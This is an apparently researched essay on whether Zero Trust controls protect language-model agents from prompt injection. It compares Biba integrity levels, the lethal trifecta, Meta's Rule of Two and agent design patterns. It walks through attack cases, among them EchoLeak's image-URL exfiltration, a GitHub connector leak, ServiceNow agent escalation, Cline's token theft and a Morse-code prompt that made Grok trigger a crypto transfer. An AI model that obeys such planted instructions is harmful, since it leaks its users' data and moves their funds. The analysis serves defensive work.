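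To pass this test, the company behind the supplier-mail assistant would have to be able to let any outsider who sends an email operate the drive and the outgoing mail, within whatever limits ordinary code enforces. If it couldn't, it shouldn't build the assistant in that form. David C would ask this early because of the history of SQL injection. Engineers have known about SQL injection for nearly thirty years, but attacks peaked only around 2010, when databases were already at the core of many websites. Better defaults made the attacks rare only after a decade of breaches. He expects a similar wave if companies add language models to most of their applications without designing for prompt injection, and this time he doesn't foresee a complete fix.

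### Harm without a forbidden action

Some injections use only actions that an agent needs to do its job. In David C's example of a recruiter's tool, hidden text in a candidate's CV contains an instruction to approve the candidate for interview. The tool needs permission to read CVs and record its assessments, so access checks let it read this CV and record a high score. Default denial, short-lived tokens and removing the tool's other permissions would not change the result.

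A gateway could require the score to be between 0 and 100, but it couldn't determine whether the candidate deserved it. Google's refund agent was an easier case because ordinary code can block a $10,000 refund by checking it against the order price in the shop's records. No record contains the right score for a CV, and if ordinary code could calculate it, the recruiter wouldn't need a language model. Companies give many jobs to language models because no fixed rule produces the answer, and often no fixed rule can check it either.

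A hijacked assistant can also pass every access check while giving a false summary. Suppose the employee asks it to summarise five suppliers' offers, and hidden text in one of them tells the model to describe that offer as the cheapest and leave out a delivery fee. The assistant reads mail it is entitled to read and answers the person who asked, so nothing leaves the company. The employee then places the order, and the purchasing system correctly records that an authorised employee placed it.

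This also makes the blast radius easy to underestimate. An assistant that can only read offers and write summaries can do almost no direct damage, so an estimate based on its permissions would be close to zero. The damage comes through the permissions of the employee who believes the summary. To include that damage, the company would have to consider what people do with the agent's answers.

Both attacks have limits. The candidate gains one interview and the supplier one order, far less than a drive full of contracts. A recruiter who reads the CV, or an employee who opens all five offers, may well discover the deception. But the company introduced the tool to save them that reading. The more people rely on it, the weaker this protection becomes, and no one will notice the deception if the score alone decides who gets an interview.

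### NIST's warning about non-person entities

The designers of Zero Trust at least partly anticipated prompt injection, though critics sometimes say they never considered it. The list of threats in *Zero Trust Architecture* includes a short section on "non-person entities", meaning software that acts under its own identity. Rose and colleagues warn that an attacker may be able to "induce or coerce" such an entity to perform a task that the attacker lacks the privilege to do.

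This describes a hijacked agent fairly well, and it appeared in 2020, two years before the term "prompt injection" existed. Rose and colleagues list the theft of an agent's credentials as a separate risk, so they understood that tricking a program and impersonating it are different attacks.

However, the warning covers only programs that help run the Zero Trust system itself, not an ordinary agent that requests files for an employee. Rose and colleagues consider false alarms and missed attacks the biggest risk from such programs, and they recommend regular retuning to reduce them. The only weakness they connect with tricking a program is that it may face a lower standard of authentication than a person, such as a single API key where a person would need a second login factor. Stronger authentication would make the program harder to impersonate, but the attacker in this case doesn't need to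 impersonate it.

Their section on stolen credentials and insiders is more relevant to the supplier-mail assistant. They concede that an attacker with valid credentials, or a malicious insider, may still reach whatever the account is allowed to reach. For example, someone with an HR employee's login and laptop could open the employee database. They propose limiting each account's access and watching for unusual access patterns.

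Rose and colleagues recognised that an attacker could trick a program or act through a valid account, so saying the framework overlooked the problem goes too far. But they didn't connect the two warnings or give the policy engine any information that would distinguish a tricked program from one doing its job.

### The assume-breach reply

Defenders of Zero Trust can accept the whole table and deny that it counts against them. In their view, passing a check means only that the requester may use this resource for now, not that the company trusts the requester. The company should have granted that permission on the assumption that an attacker might one day use it. Rose and colleagues write of reducing uncertainty, which they say nobody can eliminate. If a hijacked assistant passes six checks but can reach only a price list, the system has worked as intended. Despite its example of the leaking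 agent, Resilient Cyber still considers the principles valid, but thinks agents make them much harder to put into practice.

In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) turn this reply into a strict standard. They assume an attacker controls everything the model writes, and they call a system well governed only if the agent still can't exceed the authority someone explicitly delegated to it. They built an authorisation broker, a program that stands between agents and tools and evaluates every call. Whenever one agent passes work to another, the broker issues a new token that can only narrow the permissions.

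They then simulated 2,000 delegations in an artificial environment with 8,100 possible actions. When agents passed on one broad credential, a compromised sub-agent could reach all 8,100 actions. With the broker, it could reach 1.5 on average, exactly the actions in its delegated task. The authors work for a company that sells a product built on the same principles, and the simulation measures what an agent may reach rather than how a real model behaves. Still, it shows how much narrow delegation can limit a compromised agent's access, and that access doesn't grow when an organization adds more tools.

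Dantuluri and Sundi describe a confused deputy with the words "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." They report that the broker blocked their test of this attack. But the broker checks only the token's signature, whether anyone has revoked it, who holds it and what limits it carries, so it can block an unintended use only if the call exceeds those limits. An attacker who can achieve the goal with the remaining 1.5 actions faces no further obstacle, and the system still satisfies the standard.

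The objection therefore fails as a general case against Zero Trust, because a company can lose far less to a hijacked agent with narrow permissions than to one with access to the whole drive, even if both pass every check. The objection still holds when the attack needs only the access that the task requires. AgentDojo's restriction on tools had this weakness, though finer limits on files and recipients might leave fewer such cases. The objection is strongest for the hiring score and the false summary, where the harm comes from the agent's answer and narrower permissions don't reduce it.

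The comparison with a dishonest employee also makes the remaining risk look more familiar than it is. Companies give staff broad permissions partly because most people are honest and the rest fear dismissal or prosecution. An agent's behaviour can change with the next email it reads, and the threat of dismissal doesn't deter the person who wrote that email. Phishing fools employees too, but an attacker can't test messages on a copy of the employee. An attacker who knows which model the company uses can often get access to the same model and test wordings on it privately before sending the company anything.

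## The case for access decisions that follow the data

The six checks on the contract request return the same results whether the employee or an attacker wants the contract. Some researchers conclude that a company should keep those checks but also base the decision on what the assistant has been reading. Zero Trust allows this because its fourth tenet has an open-ended list of facts that a decision can use. If the system records what the assistant has read, a gateway for outgoing mail could apply a rule based on that record as well as one based on addresses.

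The company could then treat two identical requests to email a contract differently, depending on what the assistant has read. If it has read only the employee's instruction and the company's own files, the request can't have come from an outsider's text. If it has also read a stranger's email, the request may have come from that email, so the gateway blocks it. The gateway can check only whether an outsider had a chance to influence the request, not who wanted the contract sent.

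### The privilege-drop rule

The simplest version is a rule, mentioned by David C, that drops a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. The rule comes from an exchange on X between Baibhav Bista and Simon Willison, the blogger who coined the term "prompt injection". A company wouldn't let an outsider operate its privileged tools, so a model reading an outsider's email shouldn't be able to operate them either.

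Under this rule, once the supplier-mail assistant has opened a stranger's message, it can't open the company's shared drive or send mail in the employee's name, because the stranger can't do either. If the company lets registered suppliers download the current price list from a website, the assistant could still fetch that list while handling a supplier's mail. When it reads messages from several people, it should keep only the privileges they all share, or one sender could use another's privileges. An attacker then gains nothing by going through the assistant, because it can do only what the attacker could have done directly.

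Under least privilege, someone usually sets an agent's permissions before the work starts. Here the permissions also shrink during the work, depending on what the agent reads. The one-sentence rule doesn't specify when they are restored or what happens to a note the agent wrote while they were reduced, but an older theory covers both.

### Biba's low-water mark

Ken Biba developed that theory for the US Air Force in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977). Earlier work on military computer security concentrated on secrecy, or who could read what, but Biba was concerned with integrity, meaning whether a program keeps behaving as its makers intended.

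He distinguished direct threats from indirect ones. In a direct attack, someone writes into a protected file, and the system can stop this by checking who is writing and what the file is. In an indirect attack, someone prepares bad data that a trusted program later uses. To stop that, the system has to know at each access where the data came from and what path it took. The access checks in the contract example receive only the information needed to stop a direct attack.

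Biba's low-water-mark policy gives every program (a subject, *s*) and every file or other target (an object, *o*) an integrity level, *i*. Young (2020), in *Policies and Channels II*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Texas, states it as two rules. When a subject reads an object, the subject's new level is

i′(s) = min(i(s), i(o)).

The subject may write to an object only if

i(o) ≤ i(s).

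A program's level can therefore fall but never rise. The MITRE report adds that a program may activate only programs at or below its own level. In Clinton's Slack example, an agent got a more privileged agent to write the fix. Applied to agents, this rule would prevent that if the first agent had read something from outside.

Biba proved that information can't move to a higher integrity level under these rules. Suppose a program reads one file and writes to a second, then another program reads the second and writes to a third. After reading a file, each program's level is no higher than that file's, and it can write only at or below its own level, so the third file can't rank above the first. The proof holds whatever the programs do with the information they read, which makes it attractive for language models, since nobody can predict how a model will react to every text. However, course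 slides from Purdue note that the proof assumes a program doesn't introduce low-integrity information itself, though it may pick some up from what it reads. A model can break this assumption without an attacker, for example by inventing a bank account number.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) applies the policy to agents. Once the model reads untrusted data, its integrity level drops and it may not authorise a high-integrity action. In the supplier-mail example, level 2 could cover the employee's instructions, the company's files and sending mail in the company's name, while level 1 could cover anything an outsider wrote.

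| Step | Level of the object | Assistant's level afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the employee's request | 2 | min(2, 2) = 2 | Allowed |
| Open the price list | 2 | min(2, 2) = 2 | Allowed |
| Open the first supplier's email | 1 | min(2, 1) = 1 | Allowed |
| Open a contract | 2 | min(1, 2) = 1 | Allowed |
| Email the contract to an outside address | 2 | 1 | Blocked, because 2 > 1 |
| Email the price list to the supplier | 2 | 1 | Blocked, because 2 > 1 |

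The policy blocks both the attack and the employee's task. After reading one outside email, even a harmless one, the assistant can't send the reply it was supposed to write. Biba saw no way for a program to recover except by restarting it. But a restarted assistant would have to read the email again before answering, and its integrity level would fall again.

The result also depends on who assigns the levels. A designer might reasonably put an outsider's mailbox at level 1, because an outsider owns it. After reading the hidden text, the assistant could then send the contract to that mailbox without breaking either rule. Integrity levels protect trusted things from untrusted influence, but they don't stop secrets from leaking. To do that, the company needs a second set of labels with the rules reversed, and Young says a system with both sets should allow only accesses that pass both tests.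 Researchers call this method information-flow control. Software labels data by origin or secrecy, then decides whether to allow each action based on the labels of whatever influenced it. CaMeL and FIDES are two research systems that apply it to agents.

The labels have to be specific enough to separate data from different sources. Biba warned that a mechanism controlling whole files can't enforce a policy about parts of a file, and a mailbox that mixes colleagues' messages with strangers' messages similarly needs a label on each message. The labels also have to persist when the assistant rewrites or stores the data. Suppose the assistant summarises a stranger's email in its memory, restarts, and reads the summary back. If the summary now counts as the company's own text, the attacker's instruction has gained authority. *ClawMMU* (2026) applies the low-water mark to agent memory to prevent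 this. Anything the agent derives from several sources gets the lowest authority among them, and only the owner can raise it.

### The lethal trifecta

Labelling every message and note takes a lot of engineering. A simpler approach is to look at what an agent can do and refuse to build certain combinations. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, set out the combination that Rittenhouse and Johnson later warned against:

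- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, through any mechanism that could bring an attacker's text or images to the model;
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could be used to steal data.

To steal data through an agent, an attacker needs the agent to read untrusted content that carries the attacker's instruction, have access to private data, and have a way to send that data out. If any of these is missing, the theft fails. The way out is easy to overlook because it includes much more than email. An agent that loads an image from a web address, or shows the user a link to click, can put stolen data in the address.

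One tool can provide all three. Willison's example is a connector for GitHub, a site where programmers store code. It could read public issue reports, which anyone can write. It could also open private code and submit changes that exposed it. When researchers report such a leak, the vendor usually blocks the route the data took. But users increasingly combine tools from different vendors, and no vendor controls the combination.

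Willison advises these users to avoid the combination entirely. He distrusts products that promise to filter out injections, because a filter that catches 95% of attacks would be considered inadequate in web security. His rule is a coarse version of Biba's policy with secrecy added. It ignores the order of events, so an agent with all three capabilities breaks the rule even if it has read nothing from outside today. But a user needs only a list of the agent's tools to apply it.

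Bowley, in *Does the “lethal trifecta” kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents*, thinks people don't yet appreciate how many uses the trifecta restricts. His examples of its components are ordinary business material, such as invoices, customer emails and supplier documents.

Others can fairly object that the rule forbids too little. It covers only data theft, as Willison himself conceded in *New prompt injection papers* (2025). An injected agent could delete the price list or pay a false invoice without leaking anything.

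### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) appeared four months after Willison's post and partly builds on it. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, it says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can have access to sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

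The main addition is "change state", which covers deletions, payments and altered settings. Property [B] now includes sensitive systems as well as private data. When a task needs all three properties and the agent can't start a new session with an empty context, Meta says the agent must not run on its own and that a person or some other reliable check must approve its actions.

Meta describes an email assistant similar to the one in purchasing. It could remove [A] by reading mail only from trustworthy senders, or remove [B] by having no sensitive data, for instance by running in a test environment. It could restrict [C] by sending mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft. The purchasing assistant can't give up [A], because its job is to answer suppliers, and without [B] it would lose access to the drive that holds the price list. That leaves restricting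 [C], and Clinton also recommends letting the assistant draft emails and having a person send them.

An agent may also change configuration partway through. In Meta's example, it starts with web access but no access to internal systems, then makes a one-way switch that disables communication and gives it access to the internal systems. This is closer to Biba because the agent's permissions now depend on what it did earlier. Taken literally, though, disabling communication isn't enough, because property [C] also includes changing state. An agent that picked up an injection on the web could still delete internal records unless it were limited to reading.

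Willison liked the rule at first and thought it fixed the gap in his own. Then he noticed a problem with Meta's diagram. Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes the diagram as labeling every pair of properties "Safe" and only the three together "Danger". Posting as simonw in a discussion of his article, Willison said the "Safe" label was wrong for [A] with [C], because an agent that reads untrusted content and can change things may do harm even without access to private data. He added that an exception for this pair would undermine the rule's simplicity.

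An agent that reads untrusted content and can make changes can be dangerous even without access to secrets. Meta's example is a research assistant that browses the web and fills in forms. An injection could make it submit forms for an attacker. Biba's policy handles this case better because it limits what an agent may change after reading untrusted content, whether or not the agent has access to secrets.

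Meta claims less in its text than in the diagram. It says the rule is meant to avoid the highest-impact consequences of injection and does not cover misinformation in an agent's answer. The supplier who plants a false summary could therefore succeed even against an agent that fully complies with the rule. Meta also says the rule supplements least privilege rather than replacing it, so a company that follows the rule still needs the controls from the assume-breach argument.

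### Six ways to build the agent

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger a consequential action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can give reliable guarantees while it and its defences use current kinds of language model. They therefore propose six designs, each of which makes the agent less general.

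1. In the action-selector pattern, the model translates a request into one of a fixed set of actions and never sees the results. It can't act on untrusted content from a tool because none reaches it.
2. The plan-then-execute pattern goes a step further than the tool restriction tested in AgentDojo, because the model commits in advance to a list of calls and can't add to it. Outside data can still change what goes into a call, such as the body of an email.
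3. In the map-reduce pattern, a separate copy of the model reads each document and returns a tightly limited answer, such as yes or no, which a second step combines with the others. The copy that reads a document can't use harmful tools or pass free text to the second step.
4. In the dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, a privileged model plans and uses tools but never sees untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads the text and can't use any tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's answer under a name such as VAR, and the privileged model can use the name in a tool call without seeing the contents.
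5. In the code-then-execute pattern, the model writes a complete program before any untrusted data arrives, including calls to tools and to quarantined models. The data passes through the program but can't rewrite it.
6. In the context-minimisation pattern, the system deletes text from the model's context once it has served its purpose. If a customer's message becomes a database query and then disappears, the model can't follow instructions from it when writing the answer.

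The last pattern mainly addresses direct injection. The paper's example is a customer who asks a chatbot for a quote on a car and tries to talk it into a large discount.

The other patterns protect the choice of actions better than their contents. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues examine an email assistant that must reply with information the sender requests. A fixed plan prevents a hidden instruction from adding a step, but the instruction may still influence what the assistant searches for and writes. The reply could contain secrets encoded in invisible characters. In the two-model pattern, the quarantined model can't send anything, but an injection can still control its draft. That draft may leak whatever data the model received, or carry a new injection to a colleague.

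A careful design can narrow this considerably. Suppose the purchasing assistant fixes its plan before opening the mail. For each message from an address in the supplier register, a quarantined model selects one of the company's four price lists, and ordinary code sends that list to the same address with a standard note. The plan doesn't include contracts, and the quarantined model can only return a number from one to four, so a hidden instruction can at worst get the wrong price list sent. If the company also lets the quarantined model write the note, a hidden instruction could make the note accept the supplier's new prices on the company's behalf.

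The improvement in recruitment is similarly limited. If a separate copy of the model scores each CV, hidden text in one CV can't lower other candidates' scores, but it can still raise that CV's own score. With a label, the recruiter would at least know that the score came from text the candidate controlled. Biba considered a similar variant of his policy, which lowers the integrity level of whatever a contaminated program writes instead of forbidding the write. He rejected it for computer systems because it reveals improper changes without preventing them. But an agent has to read untrusted text to produce a score or a summary, so revealing that text's influence may be the most a label can do.

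### Useful work and controlled exceptions

The main objection to all these rules is that they block legitimate work. Biba himself admitted that his policy had "rather disagreeable behavior", because a program could lock itself out of files it needed just by reading something. Young calls this problem label creep, where levels sink further than necessary and the system becomes too cautious. He reports that only the strict one of Biba's three policies had much lasting influence. That policy would forbid a high-level assistant from opening a supplier's email at all.

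The newer designs have the same difficulty. An agent that answers questions from a database normally reads the results to decide whether it needs another query. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' safer version never shows the results to a model, so the agent can't check whether they answer the question. Meta acknowledges that its rule fits poorly with background jobs, where asking a person for approval would be disruptive or ineffective.

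How much work a company loses depends on the task. For an email assistant, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect a fixed plan to prevent little useful work in most cases, because the choice and order of actions should rarely depend on untrusted data. That seems right for "send the price list to everyone who asked for it", but less convincing for "answer today's supplier emails" if one supplier wants a price list, another wants to move a delivery, and a third disputes an invoice. The employee has let the suppliers partly decide what the assistant should do, and a plan written before anyone opens the emails can't contain every action they might reasonably request.

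Finer labels can recover some of the lost work. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), an outer agent sends a subagent to read untrusted data and receives the answer in a labelled container. The outer agent can use the container without lowering its own level, as long as it doesn't read the contents. The subagent may also use tools, which the dual LLM pattern forbids, but with restrictions once it has read untrusted data.

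Another way to save work is to revoke only the dangerous permissions at the first untrusted read, which *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) calls a fence. Choosing those permissions can be difficult. In one of the paper's examples, text in a source file makes a coding agent change a setting and then run a command that the monitor would otherwise have denied. Revoking approval for the command isn't enough, because the agent can restore it by changing the setting. The fence has to block changes to the settings and turn off automatic approval, in case the agent's plan had turned it on earlier.

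Some tasks can't succeed unless untrusted data influences a consequential action. The usual reply to this objection is to allow a few controlled exceptions, in which fixed code or a person raises the trust level of a specific value. Using fixed code this way is also an old idea. Young describes Clark and Wilson's model for commercial systems, in which only certified procedures may turn arbitrary input into protected data. In purchasing, a short program could accept a product code from a supplier's email only if it exactly matches an entry in the company's catalogue, and pass on nothing else. An attacker can choose which product code gets through but can't fit an instruction into it. This works for codes, dates and amounts within a range, but not for a disputed invoice, because no short program can decide whether the supplier's explanation is true.

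The people an access rule restrains must also be unable to trigger exceptions to it. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) requires that someone who controls only low-integrity data can never trigger one. Its system raises the authority of a stored item only when at least two independent parties support the item, through separate authenticated channels or separate administrations. If a supplier's email announces a new bank account, a second email from the same mailbox wouldn't count as confirmation.

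A person can handle cases that fixed code can't. *PerMIT* (2026) lets a value from an untrusted source reach a sensitive action only after the user confirms that exact value. However, the confirmation doesn't tie the value to the task the user approved it for.

People are also unreliable checkers. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded users may approve unsafe actions, and that even attentive users can miss data hidden in invisible characters. Skipping approval for mail to colleagues is risky even though nothing leaves the company, because an injected message could ask a colleague to approve a payment or ignore a security alert. The attacker may also influence the user. *PerMIT* acknowledges that text on the screen can steer what the user types next, which the system then treats as trusted.

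## Whether successful attacks exploited missing controls or legitimate permissions

A company could reasonably put off adopting rules that follow the data if ordinary controls would have stopped the attacks that have succeeded so far. Defenders of Zero Trust expect the published cases to involve agents with far too much access, while critics expect them to involve agents that did harm with access they needed.

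Five cases have enough published detail to tell whether a control was missing. Researchers staged three, and unknown attackers carried out the other two. A case counts as a missing control if the operator left out an ordinary restriction under which the agent could still have done its task. It counts as a success despite the controls if those restrictions were in place and the attack still succeeded.

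### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions by searching an employee's mail and files. In January 2025, the company Aim Security found that an outsider needed only to send the employee an email to make Copilot leak the information it retrieved. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the attack step by step.

The email's instructions read like a normal business request to a human, so they got past Microsoft's injection detector. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents. It followed the instructions and put sensitive details into the web address of an image in its answer. When the employee's software tried to load the image, the request carried the details out.

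Microsoft had two controls on this route. A filter removed external links from Copilot's answers, but it missed links written in a less common format. An allowlist blocked images from unknown sites, but it included a Microsoft Teams service that could fetch outside addresses on request. The attack sent the image request through this service, which forwarded it to the attacker's server.

Copilot never exceeded its permissions. It could read the employee's mail and files because the employee could, and it's hard to narrow that access without knowing what the employee will ask next. Reddy and Gujral say Copilot violated least privilege by pulling an outsider's email into the same context as internal data. This stretches the term, since an employee may well want both in one answer. They want to restrict the mixing of data from different origins, and they recommend access control based on where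 data came from.

EchoLeak depended partly on a gap in an ordinary control, Microsoft's allowlist for outgoing traffic. A tighter list would have stopped the automatic leak, so although the attack succeeded despite the controls in place, it doesn't prove that no access control could have stopped it.

Microsoft fixed the problem on its own servers in May 2025, a month before Aim published it. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips such links and images from incoming external content. Microsoft also reportedly added options to exclude outside communications from Copilot's context in some situations. These options apply a simple rule based on where data comes from.

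*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft scored the EchoLeak flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit in the sense that the product was real.

The same paper describes ShadowLeak, a similar demonstration against ChatGPT's Deep Research feature connected to Gmail. The research agent sent the request to the attacker's site from the provider's side, so a company monitoring its own browsers and computers might not have seen it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025, after a report in June. The assume-breach argument requires an enforcement point in front of every tool, and a company that rents its agent may have to rely on the vendor to put one there.

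### GitHub and ServiceNow

In Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), the agent had much more access than its task required. It used GitHub's connector for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of linking AI models to tools. The user had one public repository and several private ones. An attacker posted a problem report that contained instructions to gather information about the user in the public repository. When the user asked the agent, Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open reports, it read the private repositories and published some of their contents in the public one. The leak included the names of private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

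The connector had no bug. *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, from heise online, explains that the agent could reach private data because it worked through the user's own account. The user had asked about only one public repository, so a credential limited to that repository would have let the agent finish the task without access to private data.

By default, Claude Desktop also asks the user to confirm each tool call, but Invariant Labs observes that many users choose to allow every call and stop watching.

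Invariant Labs argues that GitHub can't fix this with a patch to the connector, and recommends limiting agents to the repositories they need. It also published a rule for its own security product that limits an agent to one repository per session. The rule would have stopped the leak, but it would also stop an agent from comparing two repositories for an honest user, even if the agent had read no outside content.

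The ServiceNow case involved two agents. ServiceNow sells software that companies use to handle internal support tickets, and its Now Assist agents can ask each other for help. AppOmni, which sells monitoring for such systems, created a user who could write tickets but couldn't read anyone else's. The user wrote a ticket that instructed an agent to copy the contents of a confidential ticket into this one, and to find a more capable agent if it couldn't do so alone.

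An administrator then asked an agent to categorise the ticket. That agent could only read and summarise tickets, so it called another agent that could change records. The second agent copied the confidential text into the attacker's ticket, where the attacker could read it. In other tests, AppOmni got agents to make an ordinary user an administrator and to email records out.

Both agents ran with the administrator's privileges, because Now Assist agents normally take on the rights of whoever starts the conversation. The attack is often described as a weak agent passing a request to a strong one, but the agents differed in their tools, not their privileges. ServiceNow's access lists correctly stopped the attacker from opening the confidential ticket and correctly let the administrator's agents open it. Checking the user's rights as well as the agent's would have made no difference, because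 the user was the administrator.

ServiceNow's own protection against prompt injection was on throughout, but the agents were not separated from each other. By default, agents deployed to the same channel join one team and can discover each other. If the company had put the categorising agent in a separate team, that agent could not have changed the attacker's ticket. Requiring a person to approve each change would also have given the administrator a chance to stop it.

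ServiceNow told AppOmni that its agents were working as intended, and it changed only the documentation. Aaron Costello, who found the problem, partly agreed, telling The Hacker News (2025) that it "isn't a bug in the AI" but the expected result of certain default settings. Customers therefore have to find and change those settings.

### Cline

Cline is a widely used AI coding tool. In December 2025, its developers set up a Claude-based agent to read and answer problem reports on GitHub. According to Cline's own *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), anyone with a GitHub account could start the agent by filing a report, and the agent could run shell commands on the machine it ran on.

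Cline had restricted the agent's GitHub credential so that the agent could read the code and write only to issues. But the agent shared a cache of reusable files with the program that published Cline's nightly releases. An attacker who controlled the agent's shell could replace files in the cache. The release program would later load those files and run the attacker's code with access to Cline's publishing credentials.

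Security researcher Adnan Khan found this route and reported it to Cline on 1 January 2026. Khan's *Clinejection* (2026) lists several later attempts to contact the company, none of which got a substantive answer. In his tests on a copy of the project, an instruction in a report's title got Claude to run his code every time. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes after he went public on 9 February, but while replacing its credentials, the company deleted the wrong token and left an exposed one active.

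On 17 February someone used that token to publish a tampered version of Cline's command-line tool. The version was available for about eight hours and installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, on the computers of people who downloaded it. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads, which may differ from the number of machines affected. Cline considers OpenClaw harmless and found no sign that anyone had taken user data, but someone with the same token could have published much more harmful software.

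The thief probably got the token by prompt injection. Khan found signs of tampering with the cache between 31 January and 3 February, and called the problem-report agent the most obvious way in. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, an independent investigation, concludes that the attacker noticed Khan's test before he published it and then used the injection to steal the credentials. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says only that an unknown actor "reportedly" did so.

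Several ordinary controls were missing. The agent didn't need a shell to answer problem reports, and Rizwan admits that giving it one was equivalent to giving one to every GitHub user. The release program didn't need to share a cache with the agent. Short-lived credentials would also have helped. Cline thought it had replaced the stolen token, but the thief was still using it eight days later. Cline has since stopped using caches in release programs and replaced its long-lived publishing tokens. Any future automation of this kind will be read-only, without a shell.

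Cline's case also shows that a company can apply least privilege to an agent's credential and still misjudge how much damage an attack could do. A reviewer who looked only at the GitHub permissions would have concluded that the worst the agent could do was write bad replies.

### The Grok wallet

In May 2026 an attacker took about $200,000 in cryptocurrency from a wallet linked to Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. Bankr, a trading service, lets X users move money by writing instructions to its bot, Bankrbot. Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, including Grok's.

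The attacker posted a message in Morse code and got Grok to decode it. Grok's public reply contained a payment instruction addressed to Bankrbot, which treated it as a genuine order and transferred 3 billion DRB tokens. For Grok, this was close to direct injection, since the attacker was the person making the request. Bankrbot received the instruction from the account that controlled the wallet, so the identity check correctly identified the sender.

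Grok's wallet could make the transfer because it held a membership token that unlocked extra rights. *X user asked Grok to translate a Morse code message* (Attack of the Fanboy) reports that the attacker sent the token to the wallet first, but *Хакер похитил $200 тысяч в криптовалюте, спрятав команду для ИИ-бота Grok* (The Insider, in Russian) reports that the attacker discovered the wallet already held one. If Attack of the Fanboy is right, an outsider could raise the agent's privileges by sending its wallet a token, which no Zero Trust policy should allow.

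The missing control is easy to identify because Bankr once had it. An earlier version of Bankrbot ignored Grok's replies to prevent this kind of attack, but the developers hadn't carried the block over to the new version. According to The Insider, Bankr restored the block after the theft and advised people who run agent wallets to restrict their keys and network addresses. Bankr's developer said that 80% of the money had been returned.

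Two weeks later an attacker got into 14 Bankr wallets. Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026) quotes Yu Xian, founder of the security firm SlowMist, who suspected prompt injection through Grok again. But one victim thought the attacker had obtained private keys, and Bankr warned users about malware. Because the cause is unsettled, this incident can't show whether attackers exploit missing controls or legitimate permissions.

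### Four cases to one

| Case | What the agent could do | What the attacker gained | Access check | What the vendor changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, 2025 (demonstration) | Read the employee's mail and files | Internal data | Read access was valid; the allowlist for outgoing requests had a hole | Fixed its servers; filtered links and images in outside content | Despite controls |
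| GitHub connector, 2025 (demonstration) | Read and write in all the user's repositories | Private project names, salary, personal plans | The user's credential was valid; no limit to one repository | No fix to the connector; researchers advised narrower access | Missing control |
| ServiceNow, 2025 (demonstration) | Read and change records with the administrator's rights | A confidential ticket; in other tests, an administrator role | The administrator's rights were valid; no separation between agents | Documentation only | Missing control |
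| Cline, 2026 (in the wild) | Read code, answer reports, run shell commands | Publishing token, probably by injection | The GitHub credential was narrow; the shell and cache were open | Removed the agent and shared caches; replaced long-lived tokens | Missing control |
| Grok and Bankr, 2026 (in the wild) | Order transfers from its wallet | About $200,000, most of it later returned | Account identity was valid; no block on Grok's replies | Restored the block | Missing control |

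Four of the five attacks, including both in the wild, exploited a missing control, while the fifth succeeded despite the controls. This favours the defenders of Zero Trust, who can point to a specific, familiar restriction that would have stopped each of the four without preventing the agent's work.

The critics can reply that all five attacks used permissions the agent really held. None of the attackers had to impersonate the agent to cause the first harmful action, although Cline's attacker later used a stolen token. This is consistent with the count, because an agent can legitimately hold permissions its task doesn't need, and in four cases the operator had granted such permissions. The critics' argument is strongest when the task needs all the permissions the agent holds, and only EchoLeak comes close to that.

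One could classify the GitHub case differently. If the user had asked the agent to fix a public bug using code from a private repository, the agent would have needed access to both, and the same hidden instruction could have caused a leak without any excess permission. The count therefore depends partly on which task the researchers chose for their demonstration.

EchoLeak is also the case most like the supplier-mail assistant, because both assistants have to read outsiders' messages and internal documents to do their jobs. Cline's agent did not need its shell access. The fact that most of the four attacks exploited missing controls is therefore less reassuring than it seems for a company with a well-designed assistant.

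### How often people try

In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for prompt injections on the public web. It searched Common Crawl, an archive that saves 2 to 3 billion pages a month. Google first used software to find typical phrases, then used its Gemini model to classify the purpose of each suspicious text, and finally had people review the results. The early searches mostly found articles explaining prompt injection.

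Most of the real injections were pranks, attempts to get a business recommended, or instructions meant to keep AI systems away. A few were meant to steal data, and some would have deleted the files on a user's computer if an agent had followed them. Google found little sophistication and saw no significant use of the data-theft methods that researchers published in 2025.

The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no absolute numbers, so cases could have risen from 100 to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. It also doesn't say whether it adjusted for the size of each monthly archive. For example, an archive of 3 billion pages is 50% larger than one of 2 billion, so a difference in size alone could produce a rise of more than 32%. The figure supports Google's modest conclusion that interest is growing, but it doesn't show how likely a company is to be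 attacked.

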